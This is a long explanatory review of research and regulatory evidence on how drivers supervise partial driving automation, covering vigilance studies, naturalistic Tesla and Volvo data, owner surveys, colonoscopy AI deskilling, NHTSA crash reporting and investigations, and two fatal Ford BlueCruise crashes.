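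On public roads, drivers whose training led them to expect more of the car took their hands off the wheel more, regardless of what the car could do. But neither the training nor the car's ability affected how fast they responded to the surprise event. Several drivers left braking for the slow vehicle to the cruise control. Telling people about a system's limits therefore seems to change their habits more easily than their reactions in an emergency, which agrees with Victor's finding that explicit warnings did not prevent crashes.

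### A pink teddy bear on the interstate

On a track, drivers may suspect that something is about to happen. *Bears in our midst* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2021), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, tested drivers' awareness in ordinary traffic without creating a hazard. In the study, 31 people drove a Mercedes alone for about an hour on a Maryland interstate. Three times, another car with an oversized pink teddy bear fixed to its back overtook them and stayed in view just ahead for about 30 seconds. The bear wore a high-visibility jacket. After the drive, a researcher asked whether they had seen anything odd about any vehicle, and how many times.

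Eight of the 31 drivers did not recall the bear, even when asked a more specific question. Another 16 recalled it but got the number of appearances wrong, and the other seven got the number right. Almost all of the 11 drivers who regularly used partial automation in their own cars, and had it on during the test, remembered the bear. The ten newcomers who drove with the automation off did less well, and the ten who had it on did worst.

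The comparison between the two groups of newcomers suggests that unfamiliar automation takes attention away from the road, perhaps because people are busy watching what the car does. This is tentative because each group had only ten people. Mueller and colleagues also infer that automation can improve awareness once drivers are used to it, but the study had no group of experienced users driving with the automation off. People who buy and regularly use such systems may already be more observant drivers. The researchers also excluded five people who kept switching the automation off, and these may have been the people most worried about it.

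During the ordinary parts of the drive, drivers who missed the bear looked straight ahead 77% of the time, compared with 71% for those who got everything right, and looked to the sides less. Tivesten and colleagues found the same fixed stare among people who later crashed. A driver monitoring system that only checks whether the eyes point forwards would rate such a driver as attentive.

Remembering the bear is also an imperfect measure of whether a driver would catch a fault. The bear required no action, and a driver could have noticed it and then forgotten it. A driver who does remember it may still assume that the car will brake for a stopped lorry.

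### Hidden drivers in real traffic

Researchers have also used the Wizard-of-Oz method on public roads, mostly to study takeover requests. In Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues' *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, every driver switched the automation off within ten seconds of a request. Drivers' responses were more closely linked to where they were looking when the request came than to how many requests they had already had. Pipkorn (2022) adds in her doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, that drivers looked at the road less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after a request. A driver can therefore be in manual control for some time before fully watching the road.

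In November 2024, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues studied eight professional driving assessors in Dutch traffic jams for *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*. The assessors sat in the back behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road, while a professional driver in front imitated a Level 3 system. The assessors took over without any request 43 times, often because they anticipated a conflict with other traffic or disliked a growing gap ahead.

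Catching silent failures requires this behaviour, and the assessors kept it up for more than an hour on average. But the researchers had told them to monitor the system and think aloud, which would keep almost anyone alert. The assessors were also experts at spotting other drivers' mistakes. The experiment shows that skilled people can supervise closely when they have a reason to, but it gives little idea of what a tired commuter would do.

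### One surprise per driver

Like the laboratory experiments with a single failure, these studies give each participant only one real surprise, so Victor's 76 drivers provide only 76 results. After the surprise in Russell's experiment, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before, and paid less attention to videos and texts.

Because these experiments can include so few surprises, the choice of event matters a great deal. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) bases its real-car tests on two crashes in which the car gave no warning, one of them at night in a construction zone. This makes the events more realistic, but past crashes may not resemble the failures of newer software.

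The hidden human driver creates another difficulty, because a skilled person drives more smoothly than most partial automation on sale. After half an hour, participants may trust the car more than they would trust a product that made a mistake every few minutes, as the cars in AAA's Los Angeles tests did. Victor's crash rate may therefore be too high for those cars. It could be a better guide to future systems that rarely go wrong, although their owners will have had months of smooth driving and no test leader in the back seat to remind them to look up.

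## Everyday use: observation and surveys

Naturalistic driving studies record what drivers do over weeks or months of ordinary use, without a test leader or staged surprises. Researchers fit a car with cameras facing the driver, the dashboard and the road, and log the car's internal signals. Earlier large studies concentrated on crashes and near-crashes. The *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017) also covers long stretches of uneventful driving and uses software to label where the driver is looking. These stretches matter because drivers' habits while the automation works largely determine whether they are watching when it fails.

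### Autopilot drivers who caught every recorded problem

The most reassuring result comes from that project. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and labelled about 8,700 of them "tricky situations", in which something on the road could have led to a crash. The Teslas in the study had covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot, which works out at one tricky situation every 13 Autopilot miles. According to Slashdot's *MIT Study*, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of cases and reacted in time in another 4.5%, and the rest were "other". No driver reacted late or missed a problem.

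Fridman and colleagues concluded that trust in Autopilot did not significantly weaken these drivers' supervision of it. They suggested this may be because Autopilot's imperfections kept drivers familiar with its limits. This fits the laboratory finding that people monitor automation better when its reliability varies.

The sample was not typical of Tesla drivers. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* points out that the researchers recruited many owners through Tesla forums and gave short-term participants more training than a normal buyer gets. Its writer discloses a personal dispute with Fridman, but these objections do not depend on it.

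A more basic problem is that the researchers looked for tricky situations only where Autopilot had disengaged. Suppose a fleet of cars has 1,000 faults, and drivers take over in 900 of them. In another 99, the car drifts towards the line while the driver is looking at a phone, then returns to its lane by itself. The last one ends in a crash. A record of takeovers would include the 900 faults that drivers caught but not the 99 that they never noticed, so it couldn't show whether drivers had caught 90% of the faults or only half.

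The lack of crashes in the data is weak evidence about the missed faults. At the US average of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about 112,500 miles on Autopilot would produce roughly 0.001 deaths.

The anticipated problems are also weak evidence about silent failures. A driver who switches Autopilot off before a confusing junction shows good judgement, but we can't tell whether Autopilot would have failed there. Only the 4.5%, or about 390 events, clearly required the driver to react to a problem that had already begun.

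### Glances away from the road

Studies of glances avoid part of this difficulty because they measure attention whether or not a fault occurs. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) compares where drivers looked before and after they switched Autopilot off on motorways, in 290 cases that involved no emergency. Off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on than in manual driving. The longest and most frequent were downwards or to the centre screen, and 22% of those lasted more than two seconds. For comparison, the most severe steering fault in the Leeds simulator took the car off the road in 2.2 seconds.

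The same group's *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing motorway traffic. Immediately after they switched Autopilot on, they looked down and at the centre screen more, and their share of hands-free driving rose by 32%. A vigilance decrement takes time to develop, so it can't explain a change this sudden. The owners seem to have used Autopilot as a chance to do something else.

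When the automation switches itself off, drivers look for an explanation. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that drivers took shorter glances at the road and often shifted their gaze between the road and the instruments. Drivers in Louw's simulator research did much the same.

### What happens when drivers take over

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled a much more varied collection of takeovers, with 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. The clips were recorded around Tampa and by volunteers elsewhere. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the automation disengaged. The car maker's system was in control in about two-thirds of the clips, and the open-source system OpenPilot in the rest.

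| What was happening at the takeover | Clips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turning | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a light or sign | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 | 16% |
| Keeping the lane or following traffic | 6,329 | 38% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

At least 60% of the takeovers accompanied an ordinary manoeuvre, so a raw count of disengagements is a poor measure of how often the automation went wrong.

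Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers from the lane-keeping and following group. The driver's own braking or steering often switches the system off. When drivers braked or steered, they began doing so before the automation disengaged in 65.6% of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

The danger often continued after the automation disengaged. Time-to-collision is the number of seconds until two vehicles would touch if both kept their current speeds. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement. In 78.5% of these, time-to-collision reached a lower point in the five seconds afterward than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. A response time measured only to the first touch of the pedal therefore leaves out part of the danger. These figures don't show that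 taking over made matters worse, because brakes need time to work and nobody knows what the automation would have done.

The team also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those, the video showed a vehicle that was missing from the logged data, appeared there late or did not match it. These 97 cases are probably the closest in the collection to perception failures in everyday traffic. But the researchers could not see what the car makers' software had detected, so the fault may have been in the recording equipment.

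The data also allow a test of the theory that drivers respond when a hazard looms faster than they expect. Wang and Zhou fitted a model to the way people braked after taking over. They then used it to predict how fast the vehicle ahead would have loomed if a person had been driving for the previous second:

excess looming = actual looming − looming predicted for a human driver

A negative result counts as zero. Suppose a car is 50 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, so looming is 5/50, or 0.10 per second. If a person would have slowed enough to bring it down to 0.09, excess looming is 0.01. Each additional 0.01 of excess looming was associated with about 20% higher odds that the automation would disengage in the next quarter of a second. This fits the theory, but the measure improved prediction only slightly, raising the AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. The model also describes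 how people brake on average, which may differ from what a particular driver expected the automation to do.

Like the Autopilot data, the collection has no clips of faults that nobody caught. It also doesn't include all the driving between clips, so it can't be used to calculate the rate of takeovers per mile.

### Learning the rhythm of attention reminders

Two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT followed drivers for a month to see how their habits changed. In the first, *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention only by detecting force on the steering wheel or use of certain controls. Its warnings began with a silent visual reminder. If the driver did not respond, it added sounds, then slowed the car and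 locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

Drivers learned to respond before the reminders escalated, but they also triggered more reminders. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week four than in week one, and the share of time they looked away from the road was nine points higher. After a reminder ended, drivers took their hands off again about a second sooner than they had at first.

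The reminders were a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers sometimes stopped a reminder with a knee. The reminders also drew drivers' eyes away from the road, because they appeared on the centre screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder and 56% during it.

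Strong penalties may have worked better. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the evidence is mostly about one person.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) acknowledges that the effect on safety is hard to measure. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a driver looks away n times an hour for L seconds each time, and must notice a fault within T seconds of its start. The driver will miss any fault that begins in the first L − T seconds of a glance away, so the vulnerable time per hour is

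n × (L − T)

If T is four seconds, 20 lapses of ten seconds leave the driver vulnerable for 120 seconds an hour. Forty lapses of five seconds involve the same total time looking away but only 40 vulnerable seconds. If T is one second, the figures rise to 180 and 160 seconds. Replacing long lapses with short ones therefore helps with slow faults but hardly at all with fast ones. The Tesla drivers also spent more time looking away around reminders, which could cancel the benefit.

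### Distraction over a month

In the second study, *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent a Volvo S90 to 29 drivers for four weeks each. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls speed but requires hands on the wheel. The researchers measured the share of time on major highways that drivers spent on distracting activities involving their hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

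| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12% | 6% | 17% | 19% |
| B (10 drivers) | 13% | 7% | 10% | 25% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15% | 32% | 19% | 34% |

Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and more distracted later. Group C was highly distracted with it from the start. Groups A and B hardly used the system, so their change is weak evidence of growing complacency. Group B's 25% distraction figure comes from about 36 minutes of driving by all ten people combined, or about nine minutes of distraction, so one long distraction by a single driver could change it a great deal.

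Group C used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours, which makes its figures more reliable. It is unclear why its results differed. Volvo had updated the software by then, and the researchers had recruited people who drove more on highways. They had also changed the training, which covered mostly the system's limits for groups A and B but its benefits for group C. Drivers in all three groups chose when to switch the system on, and they may have done so on easy stretches where they would have done other things, such as eating, even without it.

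Even so, these results are compatible with Fridman's, because a driver can handle every problem that leads to a takeover and still spend a third of the time doing something else. Whether such a driver catches a silent failure depends partly on when it happens.

### What owners believe

Cameras show what drivers do but not what they think the car can do. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023) reports a survey of 604 owners, which IIHS first released in 2022. General Motors' Super Cruise allows hands-free driving and tracks the driver's eyes, while Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist require hands on the wheel.

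| Owners who | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were comfortable letting the system drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Thought texting was safe with the system on | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| Thought texting was safe with the system off | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Had to intervene when the car did something unexpected | 25% | 48% | 23% |

Autopilot owners were about twice as likely as the others to have had an unpleasant surprise, yet many still felt comfortable not watching. The published results do not show whether the owners who had been surprised were the same ones who felt comfortable. The groups also differed in age and sex, so the system's design is only one possible explanation for the gaps between their answers.

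Most of those who felt comfortable thought only some conditions were suitable. Among the Super Cruise owners in this group, 95% named free-flowing motorways and only 5% named bad weather. They were mainly mistaken about their own role, since all three systems need supervision even on a clear motorway.

Drivers also learn limits from experience. In March 2021, Klingegård and Larsson asked users of adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance what situations had forced them to do without these systems (*System Limitation Experiences by Swedish Drivers Using ACC and LKA*). Among 461 lane-keeping users, 48% named bad weather, 45% glare and 21% darkness. Among 1,002 cruise control users, the most common answers were dirty sensors (45%) and complex traffic (43%). Only about a fifth had never been in such a situation. Among lane-keeping users, 88% were comfortable with the system on motorways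 but only 8% near roadworks.

The researchers recruited through a Facebook advertisement, and about 85% of the respondents were men, so the percentages may not apply to Swedish drivers in general. The question also did not distinguish cars that announced they could not continue from cars that simply drove badly.

Interviews give more detail about why drivers step in. Sina Nordhoff, a transport researcher, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and the test version of its Full Self-Driving, which extended the automation to city streets. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports that users took over when they expected a failure, when the car behaved strangely, or when they thought a road or the weather was unsuitable. Some also took over because passengers or other road users were uncomfortable or annoyed.

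In a companion paper, *(Mis-)use of Standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) report that users had become more relaxed with Autopilot over time. Some described letting their minds wander or even sleeping. Full Self-Driving's mistakes, by contrast, forced them to watch constantly, which they found stressful. The evidence comes from volunteers describing their own behaviour, but it fits what complacency theory predicts. It also suggests that users will watch Full Self-Driving less as it improves.

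### Not knowing a limit and not noticing it

Surveys can identify drivers who don't know a system's limits. An owner who thinks lane keeping works in heavy snow may benefit from a better manual, more honest advertising or software that blocks the feature. Many specialists think such misunderstandings are common. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,000 transport professionals, two-thirds said that advertising overstates what the systems can do, according to Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026). The survey was paid for by the brake maker Brembo and did not measure what drivers themselves believe.

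A driver can also know a limit and fail to notice when the car exceeds it. A Swedish driver who knows that lane keeping fails in glare must still notice when the car stops following the line on a particular bend in low sun. The Mountain View driver knew exactly where his car went wrong. More information would not have helped him, but an earlier alert to look up might have.

Surveys are much worse at measuring this second problem, because people can't report a fault they never noticed. The 48% of Autopilot owners who remembered an unexpected event and the takeovers recorded in a naturalistic study both exclude failures that went unnoticed. Official crash counts include some of the failures that drivers missed, but only those that led to a crash.

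### Skill loss in endoscopy

Everyday use may also weaken the skills an operator needs when the automation is absent, as Bainbridge predicted. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible polyps on the screen. Doctors then used it or worked without it depending on the date of the examination.

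The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

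A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time, and the study had no group of doctors who never used AI. The patients differed between the two periods, and the workload grew from 795 colonoscopies in the first to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. Such tools usually raise detection, so something else may have lowered the rate in the second period, although this smaller difference could be chance.

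Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the marks on the screen, and so searched less actively without them. They knew when the AI was off, so automation bias can't explain the drop. In a silent failure, an operator who has lost some skill would also believe the automation was still working.

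## Crash reports and defect investigations

Regulators mostly hear about a failure when it ends in a crash. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driving automation, and it uses these reports to decide what to investigate.

### What manufacturers must report

The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The manufacturer of a Level 2 car must report a crash if the automation was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact to the end of the crash, and if at least one of these things happened:

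- someone died or went to hospital
- an airbag deployed
- a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user

The manufacturer must report a crash within five days of learning of it. A news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the manufacturer hasn't confirmed the facts. For Levels 3 to 5, the order also covers crashes in which a vehicle needs towing and many that only damage property.

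Because of the 30-second window, a crash still counts if the automation switches itself off just before impact. Near misses are excluded, and so is a crash in which a Level 2 car drifts into a barrier and only dents its door.

### Why the reports give no crash rate

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = miles driven with the automation on × reportable crashes per mile × share of those crashes the manufacturer learns about

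Analysts can't calculate crashes per mile from these reports alone, because the order doesn't require manufacturers to state how many cars they have sold or how far those cars have travelled. The share of crashes that manufacturers learn about also varies widely, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that the automation was on.

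Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes over the same mileage. If one learns of 90 and the other of 20, the first will look four and a half times as dangerous. NHTSA warns against assuming that crash reports are statistically representative.

Tesla receives more data than most, but it also misses crashes. Its cars need a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send the data, and mostly send it only when an airbag or a similar explosive device fires. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes Autopilot crashes that investigators found but Tesla had not learned of this way, and notes that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. Tesla's published crash rates typically count only crashes in which such a device fired. Comparing these rates with the rate of all police-reported crashes would therefore make a Tesla look roughly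 five times safer than it is.

Manufacturers can ask NHTSA to keep parts of a crash report from the public, including the software version, the description of what happened, and whether the car was within its designed scope. An outsider trying to identify a silent failure would need these three fields most.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in October 2025 in which Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes in Florida and Arizona, where other vehicles hit them. Tesla's reports confirmed that driver assistance was on, but Tesla blacked out all three fields, so a reader can't tell whether the software braked for a phantom obstacle, stopped because the driver had ignored its attention reminders, or did something else. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported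 further cases with redacted records.

### Engaged but not at fault

In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that he had switched on Autopilot, but the car's data showed that he had used Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Shepardson, 2026, *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*). The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

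The reporting system counts a crash like this as one with the automation engaged, just as it would if the software had driven into the house by itself. The NTSB's preliminary findings support Tesla's claim that the driver caused the crash, but they don't show why he pressed the pedal or whether he was confused about what the car was doing.

NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot gives some idea of how often the label "engaged" is misleading. Staff reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. A raw count would have included 377 crashes that the staff set apart: 165 in which another vehicle was at fault, 81 in which Autopilot was not fully on or had nothing to do with the crash, and 131 with too little information to decide.

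### How long drivers could have seen the hazard

That investigation grew out of crashes in which Teslas hit emergency vehicles, and it ended in April 2024. Investigators also set aside FSD crashes and a few others, which left 467 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts these into three groups.

In 211 crashes, the front of the car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Another 145 cars lost traction and left the road, often in the wet, in conditions where Tesla recommended against using the system. In the remaining 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automated steering by accident by turning the wheel too hard, while cruise control kept the car moving. This is a form of mode confusion. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the steering switched off.

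For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5–10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2–5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to brake, which is normally plenty of time. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver either never braked or braked less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged, even though they had met Autopilot's requirements for showing attention.

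Late braking doesn't prove that a driver was looking away. In Victor's track experiments, drivers watched an object for several seconds and still hit it, apparently because they expected the car to act. Some drivers in NHTSA's files may have done the same.

The files leave out drivers who braked in time, so the table also can't show how often Autopilot drivers miss a hazard that is visible for five seconds or more. The table would look the same whether the 59 drivers who had that much time were among 100 who faced such a hazard or among a million.

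NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' systems, many of which let the driver adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot resisted the driver's adjustments and switched its steering off if the driver pushed harder, which could discourage drivers from steering while it was on. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier for combining a permissive system with weak checks on attention.

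In December 2023, before the investigation closed, Tesla recalled more than two million cars for a software update intended to improve the warnings and reduce mode confusion. NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked. Quartz reported that updated cars had been in crashes and that NHTSA's preliminary tests had raised concerns.

### Cameras that can't see, and cars that don't notice

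The Autopilot investigation was mainly about whether drivers were watching the road, whereas NHTSA's investigation of FSD is about whether the car can detect when its view of the road is poor.

In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely entirely on cameras. It also introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect when something impairs the cameras and warn the driver. Drivers can't easily do this themselves, because they can see fog or low sun but not how much it affects the software's ability to detect a car ahead.

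NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By the time it finished the first stage in March 2026, it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes investigators reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact, too late to be of much use.

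Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driving software and its monitor, which rely on the same cameras, therefore failed together.

Tesla began work on an improved monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the improved version might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

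Nine crashes are very few for a system available in more than two million cars, although the true number may be higher. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all the relevant crashes. The files show that the monitor can miss ordinary glare, which any driver is likely to meet. They leave out every time the monitor warned the driver in time, so they can't be used to work out what share of camera problems it detects.

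On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a step that FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026) describes as required before a recall. A second NHTSA summary with the same title (2026) reports that the agency extended the investigation to about 3.2 million cars and added six recent incidents for study. NHTSA is now concerned about the updated monitor as well as the original one.

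### What NHTSA has asked Tesla

On 2 July 2026, with the analysis still open, NHTSA sent Tesla *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a long list of questions to be answered by 12 August. In many of them, NHTSA asks for numbers that crash files lack, such as the monitor's counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses in testing, the threshold Tesla set, and the time the monitor takes to alert the driver after visibility starts to worsen. NHTSA also asks which conditions the monitor can't recognise at all.

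In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons, which may be good ones, such as too many false alarms. But a driver who is watching the road may miss a message that makes no sound.

Tesla says that both FSD and Autopilot require a fully attentive driver with hands on the wheel and that neither makes the car autonomous. In April 2025, it announced a technique called direct photon counting, which it said eliminates its cameras' problem with glare. Nearly a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

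Some of Tesla's advertising seems to contradict its warnings. In its letter, NHTSA lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about the system's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that the system could drive in a whiteout. A driver who believed these statements would have little reason to take over when visibility dropped. NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the car had met conditions it couldn't handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

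### Braking for shadows

Tesla could make its software more cautious in poor visibility, but false alarms cause problems too. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into complaints that Teslas braked for no reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) listed 354 complaints at the time. The total eventually reached about 25,900 for an estimated 695,000 cars, or one for every 27.

The car was typically traveling at highway speed with nothing ahead in its lane when it lost 10–20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers described sunny days with shadows across the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Some of the pattern in Tesla's data matched the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

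Investigators found no collisions, probably because drivers at a normal following distance had room to react. If a car loses 15 mph steadily over two seconds, a following car that keeps its speed gets about seven metres closer. That is alarming, but it would cause a crash only if the driver behind was too close or the braking went on for longer.

NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it had closed the case (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). The agency cited the low hazard to drivers and a steep fall in complaints, to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022, which may well explain much of the fall. But complaints had also risen and fallen with news coverage, so they are a poor measure of how often the cars braked unexpectedly. NHTSA adds in its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake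 Activation* (2026), that closing the case is not a finding that no defect exists.

The two investigations show how differently people report the two kinds of error. Drivers noticed whenever the car braked unnecessarily, so this error produced thousands of complaints, though no known crashes. Failure to see through glare led to nine known crashes and perhaps many more misses that nobody noticed. A manufacturer that responds mainly to complaints will therefore tend to reduce false braking, possibly while increasing silent failures. In a July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla whether this had happened, requesting details of every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, including any effect on missed detections.

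### Insurance claims and net safety

Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with crash reports. Insurers know how many cars they cover and for how long, so analysts can compare claim rates for cars with a feature and similar cars without it. Claims can also include minor crashes and crashes the manufacturer never learns about.

In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, published studies of BMW and Nissan models based on insurance claims and police crash reports. The studies found little evidence that partial automation prevented additional crashes beyond those prevented by features such as automatic emergency braking. IIHS concluded that partial automation was a convenience feature and not a safety technology.

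An insurance claim doesn't normally record whether the automation was on, which makes the automation's effect on crashes hard to detect. Suppose drivers would have had it on in 10% of the crashes that lead to claims. Total claims would fall by only 5% if automation halved those crashes, and rise by only 5% if it increased them by half. A study could easily miss a change that small, particularly if drivers who pay for the feature differ from those who don't.

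Most claims are also for minor damage, so an increase in rare, severe crashes like those in NHTSA's files could go unnoticed in claims data. A net effect near zero might mean that partial automation makes little difference, or that it prevents some crashes, such as those in which drivers drift out of their lane, but causes about as many others.

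## Accident investigations on the road, at sea and in the air

Crash files and insurance claims cover many crashes, but an accident investigation covers one in much more detail. Investigators may spend two years on it, remove the recording units from the wreck and work out what the software had detected at each moment. Two Ford crashes and the death of a pedestrian in Arizona involved learned perception. A ship that ran aground in 1995 and an airliner that crashed in 2009 did not, so comparing them with the road crashes helps to separate problems of perception from problems of supervision.

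### Two Ford crashes in hands-free mode

At 9:48 pm on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was heading east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. It hit a Honda CR-V stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E in the same mode hit a stopped Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the Elantra's driver had pulled up behind it to help. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra both died.

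| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
| Sight line to the stopped car | 1,300 feet | At least 524 feet |
| Time to cover that distance | About 12 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Last distraction alert before impact | 8 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Braking or evasive steering by car or driver | None | None |

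The Mach-E had two functions that could have slowed it. The first was adaptive cruise control, but at speeds above 65 mph it did not slow for a stationary vehicle, and both cars were going faster than that. Ford adopted this rule to avoid false alarms but did not mention it in the manual. The speed limit in San Antonio was 70 mph, so the rule could affect even drivers who obeyed the limit.

The second was automatic emergency braking. According to the manual, it detects vehicles ahead at any speed the car can reach, although performance can degrade at night. It brakes only when the camera and radar together reach the highest of six confidence levels. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake when the car is travelling at highway speed in the dark. Both cars were on roads and at speeds where Ford's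 software allowed hands-free driving, but in conditions where Ford did not expect them to brake for a stopped vehicle.

### What the Philadelphia car detected

The BlueCruise computer in the Philadelphia car saved data five times a second for the last two seconds before impact:

- **2.0 and 1.8 seconds.** It registered a moving vehicle ahead and to the right. This was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars.
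- **1.6 to 0.6 seconds.** It registered no vehicle ahead.
- **0.4 seconds.** It registered a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, with a confidence of 0 out of 5.
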